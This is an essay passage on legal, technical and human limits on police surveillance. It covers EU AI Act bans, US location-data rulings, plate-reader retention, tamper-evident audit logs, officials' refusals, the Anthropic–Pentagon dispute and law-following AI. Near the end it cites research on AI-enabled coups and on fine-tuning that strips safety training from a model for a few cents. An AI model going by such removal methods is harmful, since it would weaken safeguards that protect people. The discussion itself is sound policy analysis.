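A state that wants to use an exception must first pass its own law. Police then generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it if they ask within 24 hours. Police may not use live recognition to look for a shoplifter, an example the Commission gives. If a national parliament raised the penalty for joining a march to ten years, the offence would still not fall under the third exception, because EU law sets the list of crimes. The parliament could try classifying the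 marchers as terrorists, since terrorism is on the list.

Article 26 sets a weaker rule for searches of recorded images. Police need permission from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a particular suspect, but not to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to an offence. Naming an unknown person filmed at a banned march is an initial identification, so police would often not need permission even if the rule were in force.

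In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include most police uses of biometrics. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus left both police bans unchanged and added bans on software that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

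Both police bans have applied since February 2025, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities have had the power to enforce them since August 2025. No penalty against a police force under either ban appears to be public, and each state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. Older rules have so far had more visible effects. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. Probation officers had used it about 44,000 times a year. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec as an example of how crime prediction can help the authorities.

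No single national parliament can repeal the AI Act. The Commission has to propose a change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments have to agree. This can happen fairly quickly when industry and governments both want it. The Omnibus, for example, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

### Location searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to carry out a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that obtaining a phone's location records is a search. Investigators had used 127 days of records, with about 101 location points a day, to link Timothy Carpenter to a series of shop robberies. The majority stressed that such records let police "travel back in time" to follow anyone, including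 people who were not suspects when the phone company stored the records.

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* to shorter periods and to records held by a technology company. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. The data were anonymous at first. Officers narrowed them down in two stages, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that police had carried out a search, although they looked at only about two hours of data. Google's service recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on.

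The vote was six to three, Macdonald (2026) reported in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime, and describe precisely what they want to search.

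These requirements make police go to a judge for the data, but they don't limit what counts as a crime. Once a legislature outlaws a meeting, police can investigate it as one. A geofence may be easier to justify for a meeting than for a robbery. The main objection to the credit union warrant was that it exposed everyone nearby, and almost all of them were innocent. At an outlawed meeting, almost everyone in the room is committing the offence, and data precise to 20 metres and one floor would pick up few other people. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of assembly would usually defeat the ban, so attendees would rely on that protection far more than on *Chatrie*.

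In the two decisions, the justices distinguished location data from bank records and lists of dialled numbers, which police have been able to obtain without a warrant since the 1970s. A bank record of an old membership fee therefore has less protection than a phone's record of a visit to a meeting. Neither decision concerned number-plate cameras.

### State and city rules

State laws on number-plate data vary widely. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it leads to a stop or matches a wanted vehicle. Police there therefore can't search last week's deleted readings to find out who parked outside a meeting, even if the legislature has since banned such meetings. A 2025 Virginia law limits storage to 21 days and use to listed purposes, but these include investigating any alleged violation of the state's criminal code or a local ordinance. If Virginia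 creates an offence next year, its police can use the cameras to enforce it without a change to the privacy law. California has barred its agencies from sharing plate data with other states since 2016, and in 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for doing so.

About two dozen American cities and counties require their elected council to approve surveillance technology before police buy or use it. The ACLU published a model for such ordinances in 2016. San Francisco adopted a version in 2019 that also banned city departments from using face recognition. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

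City rules have an advantage over national privacy laws because the council that controls the cameras does not write the state's criminal code. When a state legislature creates a new offence, a city that opposes it may have no records to search. But most states can override their cities by ordinary statute, and cities can relax their own rules. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that lets police try new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. The *Washington Post* later reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not allow.

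### Limits that a majority cannot remove alone

Amending the German constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament, and even that majority may not alter the guarantee of human dignity, from which judges partly derive the right to control one's data. In 1998 parliament amended the constitution to allow the bugging of suspects' homes. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2004 but struck down much of the statute implementing it, because the statute did not protect the most private conversations.

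A two-thirds requirement for constitutional changes does not restrain a party that holds two thirds of the seats. Hungary's governing party won that many in 2010, with about 53% of the vote, and replaced the constitution the following year. In 2013 it added several rules to the new constitution that the Constitutional Court had struck down. When it changed the constitution to support the march ban in 2025, it needed no other party's votes. Poland's government lacked a two-thirds majority after 2015, but influenced the constitutional court by filling seats that the previous parliament had already filled. Germany responded to such cases in December 2024, when parliament put the number of judges and their 12-year terms into the constitution so that a simple majority can no longer change them.

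No single parliament controls an international court, and such a court can force a state to delete data. Police in England and Wales used to keep the DNA profiles of people who were arrested but never convicted, including a boy arrested at 11 and later acquitted. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that this violated the right to private life. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and police deleted more than 1.7 million profiles.

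The main weaknesses of such courts are delay and the need for governments to cooperate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2021 law almost five years after parliament passed it, when the government responsible had already lost an election. Turkey's courts have still not acquitted most of the people whose convictions the European Court of Human Rights found unfair, and Russia has left the system. Any member can leave the European Convention with six months' notice, and in Britain a simple majority in Parliament could approve this. The International Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the committee that monitors it believes states cannot leave. But the committee cannot enforce its findings, which makes the Covenant easier to ignore than the Convention.

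### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless parliament renews it. Supporters of a surveillance power must win a new vote to keep it, so opponents no longer need a majority to repeal it.

Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had an expiry date. The government used the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times and restricted it in 2015. In March 2020 the House and the Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the section expired, although agents could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

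Other temporary powers have become permanent. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, then passed the permanent Terrorism Act 2000, under which ministers banned Palestine Action. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. In 2017 its parliament moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law, set to expire at the end of 2020, and in 2021 it made them permanent. Legislators have a strong reason to renew such powers because they risk being blamed for the next attack if they let one lapse.

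A sunset clause may end a surveillance power but leave its records in place. If a law that allows police to film demonstrations expires in 2027 without requiring them to delete the films, a government elected in 2030 can search the films for people who marched with a party it has just banned. A deletion deadline prevents this. A later parliament can repeal the deadline and let police keep new films, but it cannot recover those already destroyed.

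## What can system design, and refusal by those who run the systems, prevent?

New Hampshire has a three-minute limit on keeping number-plate readings, so police can check each passing car against a list of wanted vehicles without building an archive of everyone else's journeys. The statute, published as the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, also requires cameras that cannot photograph the people in the car. Iran's police have used cameras against women driving with their hair uncovered, which they could not have done with cameras of this kind.

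Legislators have had chances to drop the rule. A 2024 bill would have raised the limit to 180 days, but the limit stayed at three minutes. The statute was due to expire in January 2027 until a short bill cancelled the expiry date, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059 (2026) Detail* (2026). The governor signed the bill in May 2026.

Deleting records quickly prevents police from searching past movements, but not from setting alerts for future ones. New Hampshire's police may look for cars registered to anyone they suspect of a crime. If the state banned a party, police could put its known members' cars on a watch list and stop them on the way to the next meeting, though they would have to get the names elsewhere.

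### What each extra week of records adds

Suppose a party meets every Monday in a hall with a number-plate camera outside, and parliament bans the party overnight. One supporter drives to a meeting about once in ten weeks. The table gives the chance that police can find that supporter in the archive of plate readings on the day of the ban. The last column assumes 100 million readings a day, roughly the number British cameras submit, according to *National ANPR Service*, a government data protection assessment.

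| Records kept for | Meetings in the archive | Chance of finding the supporter | Readings stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0% | 0.2 million |
| 7 days | 1 | 10% | 700 million |
| 21 days | 3 | 27% | 2.1 billion |
| 30 days | 4 | 34% | 3 billion |
| 1 year | 52 | 99.6% | 36.5 billion |

Short retention mostly protects occasional supporters, because someone who attends every week appears in any archive that covers seven days. It also gives people time to drop out of the records before a ban takes effect. If a ban takes two months to pass, a supporter who stops attending when ministers announce it will be gone from a 30-day archive by the time it takes effect, but will still appear in a one-year archive. This helps little if parliament acts within a day, as Hungary's did, or if police export the records while the bill is still under debate.

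Short retention also prevents police from solving some ordinary cases. The Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia* describes a burglary in which a search four days later identified the car on the security footage. In another case, officers needed the full 30 days of records to follow a trailer thief who kept changing stolen or fake plates. A seven-day limit would have kept the records needed for the first investigation but probably not the second, and a three-minute limit would have been too short for either. The police chiefs chose these examples to argue against shorter limits, so the examples don't show how often detectives need records more than a week old.

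Preservation orders can save some of the evidence that routine deletion would destroy. After a burglary, for example, police can order the operator to keep that night's readings from nearby streets while the rest are deleted as usual. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention requires its parties to provide for such orders for computer data. The orders work badly for crimes that victims discover late, because the data may already have been deleted.

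British police instead keep everything for a year and limit who can see it. At North Yorkshire Police, most staff with access can look back 90 days, and a senior officer can authorise some staff to search the full year in serious crime or counter-terrorism cases. This is much weaker protection against a new offence, because supporting a banned group is a terrorism offence in Britain, so banning a group could itself open the older records.

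Outsiders also need a way to check that deletion happens. The number of Virginia police agencies that reported keeping license plate data beyond the state's 21-day limit fell from 33 to seven in a year (Cline, 2026, *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*). These figures come from the agencies' own survey answers, and the state commission that ran the survey could not determine whether the agencies fully complied with the law.

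### Data the operator never has

Some systems are designed so that the operator does not hold users' data. Google's central store of location histories made the geofence search in the Chatrie case possible. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move these histories onto users' phones, leaving no central store for police to search. Phone networks still keep less precise location records, and police can still seize a phone.

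End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading users' messages and so from handing over their content. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about Signal users, and the company could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected. The messaging app ByLock also encrypted messages, but its server kept users' internet addresses, which Turkish police used to build lists of suspects. When people can be punished for belonging to a group, the record of who connected can matter more than what they wrote.

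Encryption can draw attention to people who use it, as it did in Turkey and at the Texas trial. This is less of a problem when encryption is common. More than two billion people use WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default, so a European police officer learns almost nothing from finding it on a phone. Officials in Xinjiang, however, treated the app as suspicious.

Governments can also press companies to weaken encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. Police have a serious reason to want access, since encryption also hides people who share images of child abuse. But a company that builds a way in for those cases cannot easily stop a later government from using it for other offences.

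### Logs that an auditor can use

Most police systems keep data, so the next protection is control over who searches it and why. One method is to leave databases with separate agencies, so that an officer who wants to match a plate, a face and a tax record needs three agencies to agree. This helps only if the agencies are willing to refuse. The US Census Bureau was a separate agency in 1942, but its new director worked to open its records.

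Another method is to make officers give a reason for every search, which Virginia made compulsory in July 2025. VCIJ at WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026) analysed 200,000 searches that nearly 150 agencies made in the first months of the new law. On the day the law took effect, a driver in Norfolk hit an officer while fleeing, and police searched for the car's plate nearly 900 times. Their reasons included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), but also "123", "inv" and "NPD", their own department's initials.

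The Norfolk searches were for a real suspect, but an auditor who sees "123" as the reason cannot tell them from searches by an officer tracking a former partner. In Northampton County, one deputy gave "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle" as the reason for more than 500 searches of over 100 plates. The sheriff agreed that these entries were too general but said the deputy was investigating drug dealing. The sheriff's office audits its searches every month and has never referred a deputy to internal affairs over a search. That could mean there was no misuse, or that the audits couldn't detect it.

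Sania and colleagues conclude from Flock and Lavender that safeguards that rely on users' cooperation are not enough, and that developers should build protections into the software. A search log designed this way would leave the officer very little to type. The software could ask for a case number, reject any number that doesn't match an open file, and copy the suspected offence from that file. It could also restrict the search to the dates and places relevant to the case.

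Software can make the log tamper-evident by chaining its entries. For each entry it calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the whole text of that entry and on the hash of the one before. Changing one letter of an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. If the force sends the latest hash to a court every evening, nobody can rewrite an earlier entry without causing a mismatch with the court's copy. The chain does not detect a lie an officer typed at the time, so somebody still has to compare entries with case files.

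Outside auditors could do this with a small sample. If 2% of the 200,000 Virginia searches were improper, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including any particular search, so it would probably miss one officer's stalking. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an officer in early 2026 over alleged personal searches of this kind. Software that looks for plates searched repeatedly without a case would be more likely to catch such searches, as would a rule that police eventually notify the car's owner.

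Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026) reports that the commission unanimously recommended barring from police work any officer who breaks the sharing rules. It also recommended fining agencies $5,000 for each record they share illegally. At the same meeting, it recommended letting police share data with federal agencies without a court order when someone is in imminent danger. Such emergencies do happen, but an auditor would have to check afterwards that each claimed emergency was real.

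None of this stops police from enforcing a new offence. If a party were banned, an officer searching for people who attended its meetings would have a valid case number and an accurate reason, and the search would pass any audit. The search log would still let journalists and voters see how police were using the new law, as Flock's logs did with immigration searches.

### SlimmeCheck

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud system, published it and then abandoned it, which makes it the best-documented case of oversight that worked. The city began work on it in 2021, the year the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The software used 15 data points and the results of past applications to select new ones for investigation, and an employee then checked those it selected. According to the city's algorithm register,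 officials planned to decide after a pilot from April to July 2023 whether the new method was better for residents.

Amsterdam changed its welfare model after tests showed bias against people without Dutch citizenship. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot on real applications, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city had followed recommended practice and spent heavily on the project. When journalists made a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

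Officials could stop more easily because they had set a test that the system could fail, and caseworkers could check whether a flagged application contained a mistake. It also helped that the system was still a pilot, so no department depended on it yet. Xinjiang's police have no comparable test for whether a person is "untrustworthy".

The evaluators examined whether the software detected welfare fraud and treated groups fairly. They had no reason to ask whether welfare fraud should be an offence. Software that identified members of a banned party equally well among men and women, and among citizens and foreigners, could pass the same tests.

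### When officials refuse

Some officials have refused to use the records or powers they had. William Austin kept census records confidential in 1939, and detectives in Utrecht let Jewish prisoners go. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia, but local leaders and commanders held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

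In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power illegitimately has so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need that cooperation. The three are mainly concerned with systems more capable than today's police software, but their argument already applies in a limited way to identifying people from records.

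In the earlier example of 2,000 people photographed at an outlawed meeting, identifying them by hand within a week takes 100 officers, while a face register reduces this to about four. If the force has 120 officers who could do the work, 21 refusals would prevent it from finishing by hand in a week, but with the register 117 would have to refuse. The register also makes leaks less likely. If each person involved has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 people and 4% with four.

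The main objection is that officials have usually done as they were told. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander was ordered in July 1942 to have Jewish civilians shot in the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at first, although Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of those assigned to shoot eventually got out of it. The Dutch clerks who compiled the card index did not even have to see anyone harmed. If refusal is this rare, replacing officials with software removes a fairly weak protection.

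But counting refusals underestimates how much the possibility of refusal protects people, because leaders who expect their officers to refuse may never give the order. Half-hearted officials can also work slowly or lose a file, as some of the Utrecht detectives effectively did. Refusal seems most likely when officials know or sympathise with the people they are supposed to act against, as in Leipzig, and least likely when the target is an unpopular minority. Automation therefore removes the most protection from groups that police officers would have been reluctant to pursue.

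### "Any lawful use"

Companies that supply AI can refuse too. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit live face recognition by police in public places and predictions that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling. The EU's AI Act contains similar bans. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, also restricts the use of its models for surveillance. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, has tested how far a supplier can insist on such limits.

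Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on the court record to summarise what followed. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

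Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about related orders against Anthropic. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a separate procurement law. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It found that the company lost the contract because it refused a term, not because of its views on regulation.

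Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law defines a supply chain risk in terms of sabotage and similar manipulation, and she thought it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect at that point. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thought the court would probably agree.

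OpenAI made its own agreement with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes. After criticism, it announced an added clause against intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a court could read it as an independent ban or as a promise to do only what the law already requires.

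The government argues that elected authorities, not vendors, should decide how the state lawfully uses its tools. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A truck manufacturer does not choose where the army drives, and a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier during an operation. The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. A company with the power to veto surveillance it considered wrong could also block programs that a democratic majority had good reason to approve.

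Amodei replied that the law has not caught up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life. A contract term that allows any lawful use also allows more whenever the law does. If Congress created a new offence, the military could use the model for whatever the new law allowed without renegotiating the contract, but a fixed ban on mass surveillance would not change.

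The government's argument is a good reason for Congress to set the limits by statute, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that declines to sell. The department could have met most of its needs by buying from someone else, and OpenAI's agreement shows how quickly it could do so. A single company's refusal provides limited protection because other suppliers may accept the terms, the company may change its policy, and anyone can download and run an open model without a supplier's permission.

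### AI that follows the law

Another approach is to build the limit into the system and base it on law instead of company policy. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse orders that would break important laws, such as constitutional protections and criminal statutes. They warn against "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to whoever gave the orders and indifferent to the law. They consider the requirement especially important for agents that work for governments.

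This answers part of the government's objection, because legislators would decide what the agent must refuse. The agent would refuse an officer who asked it to track a former partner. If it treated the principle of legality as binding, it would also refuse to help a minister prosecute people who had left a party before it was banned.

A properly enacted bad law is much harder to deal with. Germany and Danzig both adopted an analogy clause in 1935. Danzig's clause violated its constitution, so an agent that gave priority to higher law could have refused to apply it. In Germany, the government had suspended basic rights and could pass laws that departed from the constitution, so the same agent would probably have searched the police files as ordered. Some people saved lives under German occupation by breaking the law, and an agent designed never to break it would not have looked away as the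 Utrecht detectives did.

It can also be unclear, when an order arrives, whether higher law forbids it. Suppose Hungarian police had asked such an agent to match the faces of Pride marchers in June 2025. A national statute allowed it, rights groups argued that EU law did not, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on the underlying law until April 2026. An agent that obeyed statutes until a court struck them down would have identified the marchers, while one that followed its own reading of EU law would have been acting as a judge and might have been wrong. A more cautious design would keep the footage sealed and refer the question to a court, because a court can later order the state to repay a fine but cannot make officers forget whom they identified. This design would need a deadline for the court and a rule for what happens if the court misses it.

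Developers could also give the agent values beyond the law. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution under which it should refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. The company reasons that such attempts used to need many people's cooperation. This might have helped in the German case, but it raises again the objection that a private company is choosing the values. The appeals court's majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the risk. Copies of a model are also likely to respond in much the same way, so a mistake in its values affects all of its decisions, whereas human officials disagree with each other.

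Whoever controls a model can retrain it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A police force that runs its own copy of an open model could weaken an agent's refusals in the same way. A legal duty to use law-following AI would therefore need outside inspectors who can check which model the force is running.
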